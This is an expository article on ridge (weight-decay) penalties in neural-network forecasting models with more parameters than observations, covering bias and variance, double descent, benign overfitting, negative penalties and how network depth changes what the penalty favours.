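# Ridge penalties on neural-network weights in forecasting models with more parameters than observations

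## Overfitting, ridge penalties and forecasting networks

A ridge penalty is a constant multiplied by the sum of a model's squared weights. Adding it to the training loss, the error that fitting minimises, makes the fitted weights smaller. Statisticians have used it in linear regression since the 1960s, under the names ridge regression, ℓ2 penalty and Tikhonov regularisation. Its main use in forecasting is to limit overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit chance patterns in its training data that will not recur.

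This problem is acute in economic forecasting. A monthly series that starts in 1960 has fewer than 800 observations by 2024, and forecasters can't collect more from the past. Even a fairly small neural network trained on such a series has more adjustable parameters than training observations, which makes it overparameterised. Determining whether a ridge penalty makes such a network suitable for forecasting requires both mathematical analysis and tests on real series.

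### A network and its parameters

A forecasting network turns a list of predictors known in month $t$, written $x_t$, into a forecast of an outcome $h$ months later, $y_{t+h}$. For example, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) use 130 monthly predictors, including labour-market indicators, prices, credit and asset prices, to forecast the next month's change in the US unemployment rate.

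Between the predictors and the forecast sit one or more hidden layers, each a row of units. A unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function, the activation. For hidden layer $i$ the whole operation is

$$x^{(i)} = a\big(W^{(i)}x^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}\big), \qquad x^{(0)} = x_t,$$

where the matrix $W^{(i)}$ holds the weights, $b^{(i)}$ the biases, and $a$ is the activation. After the last hidden layer, number $d$, the output layer forms a plain weighted sum, $\gamma^\top x^{(d)} + c$, and this is the forecast. The output weights $\gamma$ count as a layer too, so the depth of the network is $L = d + 1$. With no hidden layers at all, the formula is ordinary linear regression.

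The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative inputs by a slope between 0 and 1. It is the same as the ReLU when the slope is 0, and when the slope is 1 it is linear, so the network can produce only linear functions of its predictors, however many layers it has. Clark, Hyndman and colleagues (2020), in *Modern strategies for time series regression*, describe the last hidden layer as a set of new predictors built from the old ones, and the output layer as a linear regression on them. Unlike ordinary regression, training a network adjusts these new predictors along with the regression coefficients. Training starts from small or random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the training loss, such as the sum of squared forecast errors.

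The largest network that Chi and colleagues considered has two hidden layers of 8 units and 1,129 parameters, of which 1,112 are weights and 17 are biases or constants. Each unit in the first layer has 130 weights and a bias, which makes 1,048 parameters. The second layer has 8 × 8 weights and 8 biases, another 72, and the output layer has 8 weights and the constant $c$. When the first forecast is due, in January 1980, there are about 240 months of data, starting in February 1960. The parameter ratio, parameters divided by observations, is then about 4.7. Even a network with a single hidden layer of 2 units has 265 parameters, more than the number of months available. The largest network still has more parameters than observations in January 2024, when the sample has grown to 768 months.

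The number of parameters can overstate a network's flexibility, though. If the leaky ReLU's slope is 1, the network is linear, and its 1,129 parameters can only represent functions that a linear regression with 130 coefficients and an intercept could also represent. That regression has 131 parameters, well below the 240 observations.

### Fitting noise

Predictors can account for only part of an outcome such as the monthly change in unemployment. The rest is noise, from sources such as measurement error, a strike or a hurricane. A flexible enough model can fit both parts in the training data and achieve a very low training loss. But next month's noise will be different, so whatever the model learned from the old noise makes its forecast less accurate.

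A toy example shows where the freedom comes from. Suppose we want to forecast month 4 from three past months of data on four predictors, using a linear model with four coefficients and no intercept.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Month 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Month 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Month 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |

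An exact fit has to satisfy three equations, $\beta_1+\beta_4=1$, $\beta_2+\beta_4=2$ and $\beta_3+\beta_4=1$. If $\beta_4=s$, the other three coefficients are $1-s$, $2-s$ and $1-s$. Since $s$ can be any number, infinitely many fits have zero training error. Their forecast for month 4 is $3-2s$, which is 3 when $s=0$, 1 when $s=1$ and −7 when $s=5$. The three months of data don't favour any of these fits over another, but their coefficients differ in size. The squares of the coefficients sum to 6, 2 and 66 respectively, and $s=1$ gives the smallest sum of all the exact fits.

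Networks behave similarly, except that the set of exact fits is curved. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991), Krogh and Hertz pointed out that when a network with $W$ parameters can fit $p$ training examples exactly, and $p$ is smaller than $W$, the exact fits form a surface of at least $W-p$ dimensions. If the unemployment network can fit its first two decades exactly, that surface has about 890 dimensions. Krogh and Hertz concluded, in line with the folk wisdom of the time, that one should not expect good forecasts of new cases in this situation. Later work has qualified that view, because in some models test error peaks near the point where an exact fit first becomes possible and falls again as parameters are added, a pattern called double descent.

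Bias and variance are two sources of forecast error. Both describe the forecasts a model would make for the same month if it were refitted many times, each time with a fresh draw of the training noise. Bias, which here is unrelated to the constants $b^{(i)}$, is the gap between the average of these forecasts and the predictable part of that month's outcome. Variance is the spread of the forecasts around their average. Under squared error, the expected loss on a new month is the squared bias plus the variance plus the noise in that month's outcome, which no model can remove. An overfitted model typically has high variance.

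### The penalised objective

The ridge penalty accepts some bias in return for less variance. With $\ell$ for the loss on a single forecast, training now minimises

$$\sum_{t}\ell\big(y_{t+h},\,f(x_t;\theta)\big)\;+\;\lambda\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_F^2+\lVert\gamma\rVert_2^2\right),$$

where $f(x_t;\theta)$ is the network's forecast, $\theta$ stands for all its parameters and $\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_F^2$ is simply the sum of the squared entries of $W^{(i)}$. The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. This is the form that Chi and colleagues use. The sum covers the weights of every layer and leaves out the biases and $c$, in line with the usual practice in regression of not penalising the intercept. Practice does vary: Krogh and Hertz penalised every free parameter.

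The scale of $\lambda$ also varies, so values from different papers are hard to compare. Some modellers put $\lambda/2$ in front of the penalty, and some divide the loss, but not the penalty, by the number of observations. With 239 training pairs, a $\lambda$ of 1 on the summed loss is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of about 0.004 on the average loss.

At $\lambda=0$ there is no penalty, and training can fit noise as well as signal. A very small positive $\lambda$ selects, among the exact fits, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which in the toy example is $s=1$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, every weight goes to zero and only the unpenalised constant $c$ remains. The forecast is then the same every month, and under squared error it is the historical average. Chi and colleagues forecast quantiles (a quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with a chosen probability),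 so their forecast becomes the unconditional quantile, which is computed from past outcomes without predictors.

The toy example can put numbers on the range in between. Let the true coefficients be 0, 1, 0 and 1, so that the outcomes in the table are the noise-free ones and the right forecast for month 4 is 1. Now add independent noise with variance 1 to each of the three outcomes, and add $\lambda$ times the sum of squared coefficients to the summed squared errors. The forecast for month 4 then has these properties:

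| Penalty strength | Average forecast | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Without limit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

(The last forecast is 0 because the toy model has no intercept.) A moderate penalty cuts the variance by more than two thirds and adds a little bias. The best penalty depends on the noise. If the noise variance were below about 0.17, the near-zero penalty would do better than $\lambda=1$. The example also favors the near-zero penalty because the true coefficients coincide with the smallest exact fit, which is not the case in general. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, notes that when coefficients outnumber observations, any part of the true coefficients in a direction where the training predictors don't vary adds to the bias, whatever the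 value of $\lambda$.

### The penalty as a prior belief

There is a second way to arrive at the same objective. Suppose that before seeing any data a forecaster believes each weight to be a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and believes the noise to be normal with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the probability of the weights given the data is, up to a constant,

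$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\sum_t\big(y_{t+h}-f(x_t;\theta)\big)^2+\frac{1}{2\sigma_w^2}\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ gives the ridge objective, with $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_w^2$. The penalty should be stronger when the data are noisier or when the forecaster believes more firmly that the weights are small. The ridge estimate is the posterior mean of the coefficients in a linear model, but in a network it is only the posterior mode, or one of several local modes. Krogh and Hertz reached the same ratio for a linear network without assuming normal distributions. They found that the best penalty strength on average is the noise variance divided by the mean squared true weight.

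A ridge penalty with a single $\lambda$ for all weights amounts to assuming that they are of similar size, which is one reason forecasters first put predictors on a common scale.

The ℓ1 penalty, or lasso, sums the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which corresponds to a prior with a sharper peak at zero. It sets some weights to exactly zero, so it selects predictors as well as shrinking their weights. Chi and colleagues preferred the ridge penalty because they saw no strong theory or evidence in favour of forecasting models that drop most predictors.

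### From integral equations to networks

The idea is older than its use in statistics. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Tikhonov-Phillips regularization*, D.L. Phillips and A.N. Tikhonov each studied, in the early 1960s, a class of integral equations in which a tiny error in the data can change the solution enormously. Their remedy, which Tikhonov (1963) set out in *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization*, was to minimise the misfit plus a constant times a squared measure of the solution's size or roughness. The constant must be large enough to remove the instability but not so large that it smooths away real information.

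Statisticians faced a similar instability in regression with strongly correlated predictors. A.E. Hoerl proposed the ridge remedy in 1962, and Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proved that some positive penalty strength always produces coefficients with a smaller expected squared error than least squares does. The theorem covers only linear models in which least squares has a unique answer, which excludes models with more parameters than observations. The range of penalties for which it guarantees an improvement also depends on the unknown coefficients and noise.

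The ridge penalty appeared in the neural-network literature as weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. The two are equivalent under plain gradient descent, but not under every training method. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, credited weight decay to proposals by Hinton and Le Cun in 1987 and recognised it as ridge regression. Their own variant, from around 1990, penalises small weights by their squares but levels off for large ones. They applied it to daily exchange rates, using a network with 61 inputs and 5 hidden units to predict the German mark's move from each Monday to Tuesday. Networks trained without protection against overfitting failed on new data almost from the start of training. The penalised network explained between 2.5 and 4 per cent of the variance.

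### Judging forecasts on later data

Whether 4 per cent is a good result depends on the benchmark. Weigend and colleagues compared their network with a random walk, under which the best forecast of tomorrow's change is zero, and by that standard the result was significantly better than chance. A random walk is a naive benchmark, meaning a forecast that uses no predictors. Other naive benchmarks include the historical average and the unconditional quantile.

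As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, a penalised network turns into the naive benchmark. If the unpenalised network forecasts terribly, almost any shrinkage will improve it, and a heavily penalised version may win the comparison merely because it no longer uses its predictors. Beating the unpenalised network can therefore show that the penalty reduces overfitting, but the penalised network must also beat the naive benchmark to show that it has found useful information in its predictors.

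It also requires data not used in the fitting. Training error is no guide, because every exact fit in the toy example had a training error of zero. With time series, the new data should come later than the training data, because forecasters have to predict the future from the past. A random split would let a model train on March and May and then be tested on April.

A modeller who uses a holdout period to choose $\lambda$ needs a second one to judge the forecasts. Chi and colleagues therefore split theirs in two. From January 1980, they refit the network each month on all data up to that point. They use the forecasts up to January 2000, the validation sample, to choose the penalty strength and the size of the network, then keep those choices fixed and evaluate the forecasts for later years, the test sample. The validation scores overstate the network's accuracy because $\lambda$ was chosen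 to perform well in those months. The same separation is needed when a researcher fixes the penalty strength in advance. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) objects to a fixed value in earlier work on stock returns on the ground that it was chosen using the full data, including months that a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

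## Exact results for linear models

Linear regression is a network with no hidden layers, and the effect of a ridge penalty on it has an exact formula. Linear models also show double descent, so they are the easiest models in which to study why test error peaks near the interpolation threshold and how a ridge penalty affects that peak.

### Shrinkage by direction

Let $X$ be the table of training data, with $n$ rows for the months and $p$ columns for the predictors, and let $y$ hold the $n$ outcomes. Leaving out the intercept, the ridge coefficients on the summed loss are

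$$\hat\beta_\lambda=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The singular value decomposition splits the data table into pieces, $X=\sum_j d_j u_j v_j^\top$. Each $v_j$ is a direction, a list of $p$ weights whose squares sum to one, and it defines a combination of the predictors. The squared singular value $d_j^2$ is the sum of that combination's squared values over the $n$ months, so $d_j$ measures how much the combination varied in the sample. If two employment series rise and fall together, their sum varies a lot and has a large singular value, while their difference varies little and has a small one.

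Substituting the decomposition into the ridge formula gives the coefficient along each direction:

$$v_j^\top\hat\beta_\lambda=\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}\cdot\frac{u_j^\top y}{d_j}.$$

The last factor is the least-squares coefficient. Ridge multiplies it by $d_j^2/(d_j^2+\lambda)$, which is one half when $d_j^2=\lambda$, close to one when $d_j^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$, and close to zero when it is much smaller. Along a direction in which the predictors never varied ($d_j=0$), the ridge coefficient is zero.

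This pattern of shrinkage suits noisy data. If the outcomes contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the least-squares coefficient along $v_j$ has variance $\sigma^2/d_j^2$, so ridge shrinks the noisiest coefficients most. But if the outcome depends on the difference between the two employment series, ridge removes most of that signal along with the noise. The penalty works best when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of predictors that vary a lot, which factor models also assume.

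In the toy example with three months and four predictors, the squared singular values are 4, 1 and 1, and the predictors don't vary along the fourth direction. The strong direction is proportional to $(1,1,1,3)$. With noise-free outcomes, the smallest exact fit forecasts 1 for month 4, with two thirds coming from the strong direction and one third from the two weaker ones. A penalty of $\lambda=1$ keeps 80 per cent of the strong part and 50 per cent of the rest, so the forecast becomes $0.8\times\tfrac23+0.5\times\tfrac13=0.70$, which matches the average forecast found earlier for that penalty.

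### Effective degrees of freedom

The sum of the shares,

$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda)=\sum_j\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda},$$

is the model's effective degrees of freedom. It measures how strongly the fitted values follow the training data. More precisely, it equals the covariance between each outcome and its own fitted value, summed over the training months and divided by the noise variance. For the toy data it falls quickly:

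| Penalty strength | Share kept, strong direction | Share kept, each weaker direction | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The model has four coefficients in every row, so the parameter count doesn't reflect the change. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* gives a more extreme example, in which a regression with 1,000 predictors and a penalty of a billion has about one effective degree of freedom, while an unpenalised regression with 15 predictors has 16. Both figures include one for an unpenalised intercept.

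The same paper gives the limit at zero penalty as the number of predictors plus one, which holds only when there are enough observations to determine every coefficient. When predictors outnumber observations, the limit is the number of observations, as in the toy model, where the limit is 3.

### Double descent

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, ridge keeps the whole least-squares coefficient along every direction that varied in the sample and still assigns zero to the others. The result is the ridgeless estimator. When $p>n$ and no month's predictors duplicate a combination of other months', it is

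$$\hat\beta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y,$$

the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Theorists study it partly because plain gradient descent on the unpenalised loss also ends there if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps.

Suppose a forecaster keeps adding predictors while the number of months stays fixed. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, give the exact cost of least squares for normally distributed predictors, independent from month to month, with fewer predictors than months. The expected squared error on a new month exceeds the unavoidable noise by

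$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

With 240 months and 130 predictors, as in the unemployment example, this excess error is about $1.2\sigma^2$, so a forecaster who had to estimate the coefficients would make more than twice the error of one who knew them. With 230 predictors, the excess is about $26\sigma^2$. The formula is the same whether or not the predictors are correlated.

Beyond the threshold the formula no longer applies, because the error now includes bias as well as variance. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out both sides for large samples. In their simplest case the predictors are independent of each other and have mean zero and variance one. The true coefficients have squares summing to $r^2$, the signal size, and the number of observations grows in step with the number of predictors. With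 $\gamma=p/n$ now standing for the parameter ratio, the ridgeless excess error approaches

$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1}, & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

The bias term comes from the $p-n$ directions that the sample leaves out, along which the ridgeless coefficients are zero. If the true coefficients have no preferred direction, the observed part holds an average share $n/p=1/\gamma$ of their squared size, and the estimator misses the remaining $(\gamma-1)/\gamma$. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* inverts this factor and prints the term as $r^2\gamma/(\gamma-1)$. That would exceed $r^2$, which is impossible for an estimator that only leaves out part of the signal. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument about stock returns, which concerns the case $r^2=0$.

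The variance term produces the peak. Near $\gamma=1$ the data table has some very small singular values, and an exact fit divides by them. With 240 months and 264 predictors, the smallest $d_j^2$ is around 0.6, while the average over the 240 observed directions is 264. Noise along the weakest direction therefore produces very large coefficients. Doubling the number of predictors to 480 raises the smallest $d_j^2$ to about 41, so the same noise inflates the coefficients far less.

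Hastie and colleagues also explain the second descent through the size of the coefficients. With more predictors, the estimator can reproduce the same outcomes with smaller coefficients, so the coefficients shrink even without an explicit penalty. If $r^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1, the squared fitted coefficients sum to about 10.9 at $\gamma=1.1$ and only 0.21 at $\gamma=10$.

### What the best penalty achieves

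For the same independent predictors, Hastie and colleagues found that the best penalty is $\sigma^2\gamma/r^2$ when the loss averages the squared errors, and $n$ times as large, or $\sigma^2p/r^2$, when it sums them. Since $r^2/p$ is the mean squared true coefficient, the latter is the same ratio of noise variance to coefficient variance that the Bayesian argument gives.

With $r^2=\sigma^2=1$, always forecasting zero has an excess error of 1. Because the variables have mean zero, this plays the part of the historical-average benchmark. The excess error of ridge at its best $\lambda$ simplifies to $(\sqrt{1+4\gamma^2}-1)/(2\gamma)$, which gives the following comparison:

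| Parameter ratio $\gamma$ | Ridgeless squared bias | Ridgeless variance | Ridgeless excess error | Best ridge excess error | Best ridge effective degrees of freedom per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10.00 | 10.09 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

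The best penalty removes the peak entirely, and experiments with tuned penalties in neural networks show a similar effect. At $\gamma=1.1$ with 240 months, the best $\lambda$ on the summed loss is 264. With this penalty, the direction with $d_j^2$ near 0.6 keeps about 0.2 per cent of its least-squares coefficient, so noise in that coefficient has little effect. Near the threshold, the ridgeless model uses about one degree of freedom per observation, while the best ridge model uses well under half that.

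Tuning the penalty prevents the damage from fitting noise, but ridge's error still rises steadily down the table because the signal stays the same size while the number of coefficients sharing it grows. By $\gamma=10$, even the best penalty improves on the zero forecast by only 5 per cent.

Many economic outcomes are harder to predict than this example, in which knowing the coefficients perfectly would explain half the variance. Suppose instead that $r^2=0.04$ and $\sigma^2=1$, so that the predictors could explain at most just under 4 per cent of the variance, and take the unemployment network's starting ratio of 4.7. With independent, equal-variance predictors, the ridgeless model's excess error is about 7.5 times that of the zero forecast. The best ridge model's excess error is only 0.8 per cent lower than the zero forecast's, but comparing it with the ridgeless model alone would make the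 improvement look enormous. The best penalty grows without limit as $r^2$ goes to zero, which becomes important for stock returns.

Hastie and colleagues show that with more predictors than observations, ridgeless regression never beats the zero estimator, which sets every coefficient to zero, when the signal strength $r^2$ is at most the noise variance $\sigma^2$. When $r^2=5\sigma^2$, it beats the zero estimator once $\gamma$, the ratio of predictors to observations, passes 1.25, and its error in the overparameterised range is lowest at about $\gamma=1.8$.

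All these figures assume that extra predictors bring no extra signal. Hastie and colleagues also study a forecaster who sees only some of the relevant predictors and captures more of the signal by adding others. In that setting the lowest ridgeless error can lie beyond the threshold. With a tuned penalty, the error in their example is lowest near $\gamma=1$, where the ridgeless estimator has its highest error, so ridgeless error may be a poor guide to choosing the size of a penalized model.

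### When an exact fit does little harm

Double descent means only that the error falls again after its peak. At $\gamma=10$ in the table, the ridgeless model's error has fallen from the peak but is still slightly higher than that of forecasting zero. Benign overfitting is a stronger property, which requires a model that fits noisy training data exactly to forecast almost as well as the true coefficients would. It can't occur with independent predictors of equal variance, because the bias is small only near $\gamma=1$, where the variance diverges.

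Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, identified which patterns of predictor variance allow benign overfitting. The predictors must have few high-variance directions compared with the number of observations. The remaining low-variance directions must far outnumber the observations and have fairly similar variances. The total variance of all directions, divided by the largest variance in any one direction, must also be small compared with the number of observations, so that the low-variance directions don't obscure the signal.

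The reasoning is that an exact fit has to put the noise somewhere. In a strong direction, a wrong coefficient changes the forecast a lot. If the fit can spread the noise over thousands of weak directions, each wrong coefficient multiplies a combination of predictors that barely varies, and the errors mostly cancel in a new month. Up to constant factors, Bartlett and colleagues found that noise contributes

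$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right)$$

to the excess error, where $k$ is the number of strong directions and $R$ is the effective number of weak ones, defined as the square of their summed variances divided by the sum of their squared variances. A thousand weak directions of equal variance give $R=1{,}000$. If half of them have only a hundredth of the variance of the others, $R$ drops to about 510, because the weaker half can absorb little of the noise.

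With 240 months, 5 strong directions and 24,000 equal weak ones, the expression in brackets is about 0.03. Economic datasets have far fewer weak directions. Carriero and colleagues put typical macroeconomic panels at 100 to 200 predictors and 200 to 700 months. They show that a few common factors behind the predictors can supply the strong directions, and that the weak ones are even enough if the series-specific variances are similar. To make up for the shortage of weak directions, they add synthetic copies of the dataset, which keep the estimated factors and replace the series-specific part with fresh random noise. As the number of copies grows, the exact fit turns into a form of ridge regression, with a penalty that depends on the total series-specific variance.

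If the number of directions is infinite and their variances stay fixed as the sample grows, the conditions hold only when the variances fall off at almost exactly one rate. Bartlett and colleagues found the conditions much less restrictive when the number of predictors grows faster than the sample and every predictor contains a little independent noise. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) arrives at the same conditions when the size of the coefficients is measured by their squares, but finds that for other measures, such as the sum of absolute values, the results can differ sharply between normal and non-normal data.

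### Why weak predictors act like a penalty

The synthetic copies work through a mechanism that also operates in ordinary data. An equivalent way to write the ridge solution is

$$\hat\beta_\lambda=X^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ has a row and a column for each month, and its entries measure how similar the months' predictors are. Adding $q$ predictors of pure noise, each with variance $\tau/q$, raises each diagonal entry by about $\tau$. The off-diagonal entries hardly change, because the products of unrelated noise average out. For large $q$ the matrix therefore becomes approximately $XX^\top+\tau I$, and the ridgeless fit on the enlarged dataset gives the original predictors the coefficients of a ridge regression with $\lambda=\tau$.

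In the toy example, adding 10,000 noise predictors with variance 0.0001 each has nearly the same effect as a penalty of 1. The ridgeless model's error for month 4, excluding that month's own noise, falls from 0.75 to about 0.31, even though the new predictors contain no information.

Kobak and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2020. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) restates it and quotes their description of added noise as an "arguably bizarre but viable regularization strategy".

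### Zero and negative penalties

If weak predictors already supply a penalty, the best explicit penalty is smaller. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) puts this as a subtraction: with $p_0$ informative predictors, the best explicit penalty on the summed loss is about

$$\frac{p_0\sigma^2}{r^2}-\lambda_w,$$

where $\lambda_w$ is the penalty that the noise predictors supply. With ten informative predictors, $\sigma^2=1$ and $r^2=2$, the best total penalty is 5. If the noise predictors supply 5, the best explicit penalty is zero. If they supply 8, it is −3.

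Hastie and colleagues analyzed a model that resembles an economic panel. A few hidden variables determine the outcome, and every predictor is a noisy measurement of them. Each additional predictor helps to average out the measurement noise, so the forecast error keeps falling as predictors are added beyond the threshold. With many more predictors than observations, the best explicit penalty $\lambda$ is zero even when the outcomes are noisy, because the measurement noise already acts as a ridge penalty.

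Kobak and colleagues had observed that a negative penalty could give the best predictions on real high-dimensional data. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, established when this happens. In their large-sample analysis, the best penalty is negative when predictors outnumber observations, the signal is large relative to the noise, and the outcome depends mainly on the high-variance directions. It is never negative when there are fewer predictors than observations, when all predictors have equal variance (as in the table above), or when the signal has no preferred direction.

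However, a negative penalty is hard to use. It multiplies each least-squares coefficient by $d_j^2/(d_j^2-|\lambda|)$, which is greater than one. In the toy example, $\lambda=-0.5$ enlarges the coefficient along the strong direction by 14 per cent and doubles the other two, which are the noisiest. At $\lambda=-1$ the formula divides by zero for those two. With more predictors than observations, the penalised loss has no minimum, because coefficients along unobserved directions can grow without limit, lowering the loss without changing the fit. The formula applies only if those coefficients are fixed at zero.

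In *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, Zhao (2026) considers a model with a few strong directions and many equal weak ones, where the negative penalty that would cancel the implicit penalty lies outside the permitted range. Zhao instead runs gradient descent with a larger negative penalty and stops it early, after it has enlarged the strong coefficients but before the weak ones grow too large.

Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, make a different case for negative values. They consider small datasets with a fixed set of features, no more than there are observations, and an outcome that depends on weak directions. Ordinary ridge does badly there because it shrinks the coefficients that matter. Wu and Xu's result appears to exclude a negative optimum with so few features, but Kim and Oh start from a positive penalty that is already too strong and show that the best correction is to lower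 it. For a forecaster, the two results support searching over penalties close to zero, but they give little reason to expect a negative penalty to help when the signal is weak, as it often is in economic data.

### Dependent data, changing relationships and learned features

Most of these formulas treat the training months as independent draws, but unemployment, interest rates and prices are correlated from one month to the next. Carriero and colleagues draw on a 2025 extension by Nakakita and Imaizumi, in which the conditions for benign overfitting still apply to dependent data but the variance term is larger. The extension requires different combinations of predictors to have broadly similar persistence, which excludes datasets where some combinations drift almost like random walks and others are pure noise. The general mechanism therefore still applies under some dependence, but the figures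 in the table are not estimates for a monthly series.

The formulas also assume that the coefficients in the training data still hold when the forecast is made. A recession or a new monetary policy can change them, and then even a perfect estimate of the old coefficients is a biased estimate of the new ones. The best penalty can change too. For the summed loss it is $\sigma^2p/r^2$, so it doubles if the noise variance $\sigma^2$ doubles or the signal size $r^2$ halves. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) studies how to choose a ridge penalty when the test data follow a different distribution from the training data.

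The last limitation is that a trained network is not a linear regression. Hastie and colleagues prove that the ridgeless formulas also hold for one type of random-feature model, whose hidden weights are random and frozen, provided the activation has no linear component and the true coefficients have no preferred direction. They also point to theory in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model because training barely changes its weights. In both cases the output layer works with fixed predictors, which in their words are "not learned, but observed". A forecasting network normally changes its hidden weights during training, and the penalty applies to them too. The singular values of the last hidden layer then also depend on $\lambda$, so the share $d_j^2/(d_j^2+\lambda)$ no longer describes the whole effect of the penalty.

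## How depth changes what the penalty favours

The penalty acts on the weights of every layer, but a network's forecast depends only on how those weights combine. Many different sets of weights give the same forecasts, and the penalty favours the set with the smallest sum of squares. Depth changes how small that sum can be for one function compared with another, and so changes which functions the penalty favours.

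### The cheapest weights for a function

Take a network with one predictor, one linear hidden unit and no biases. If the hidden weight is $u$ and the output weight is $v$, the forecast is $uvx$, so the coefficient on the predictor is $\beta=uv$. A coefficient of 6 can come from weights of 1 and 6, whose squares sum to 37, from 2 and 3, whose squares sum to 13, or from $\sqrt6$ twice, which gives 12. No pair does better than 12, because $(|u|-|v|)^2$ can't be negative and therefore

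$$u^2+v^2\;\ge\;2|uv|=2|\beta| ,$$

with equality when the two weights have the same size. At the best weights, the penalty $\lambda(u^2+v^2)$ is $2\lambda|\beta|$. This is a lasso penalty on the coefficient, even though every term in the original penalty is a square.

The representation cost $R(f)$ of a function $f$ is the smallest sum of squared weights with which an architecture can produce $f$. The training loss depends on the weights only through $f$, so the best weights for any $f$ are those with the smallest sum of squares. Penalised training, if it finds the best solution, therefore minimises the loss of $f$ plus $\lambda R(f)$ over all the functions that the network can produce. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) traces this idea to work on smoothing splines in the 1970s. That paper divides the sum of squares by the depth, and some other authors halve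 it. The costs here are plain sums unless stated otherwise.

With $L$ weights in a chain instead of two, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives a minimum penalty of $L|\beta|^{2/L}$, again reached when the weights are equal in size.

### Linear networks with several outcomes

A linear network that forecasts several outcomes at once multiplies the predictors by $A=W_L\cdots W_1$, a matrix with one row per outcome and one column per predictor. Here $W_L$ holds the output weights. Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, proved that

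$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=A}\;\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2\;=\;L\sum_j\sigma_j(A)^{2/L},$$

where the $\sigma_j(A)$ are the singular values of $A$. Each hidden layer needs at least as many units as $A$ has nonzero singular values, a number called the rank. In the cheapest network, every layer contributes the $L$-th root of each singular value, just as the weights in the chain share the work equally.

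At $L=1$ the formula is the sum of squared coefficients, the ordinary ridge penalty. At $L=2$ it is twice the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. As $L$ grows, $\sigma^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every nonzero $\sigma$, so the penalty per layer approaches the rank. The next table compares two matrices with the same sum of squared coefficients. One has two singular values of 1, and the other has a single nonzero singular value of $\sqrt2$.

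| Depth $L$ | Cost per layer, rank 2 | Cost per layer, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.07 |

Plain ridge penalises the two matrices equally, while the penalty in a deep network strongly favours the second, which has rank 1. A rank-1 matrix makes every forecast a multiple of the same combination of predictors, as in a model with one common factor. This should improve forecasts if one factor drives unemployment, inflation and output, and worsen them if they need separate factors.

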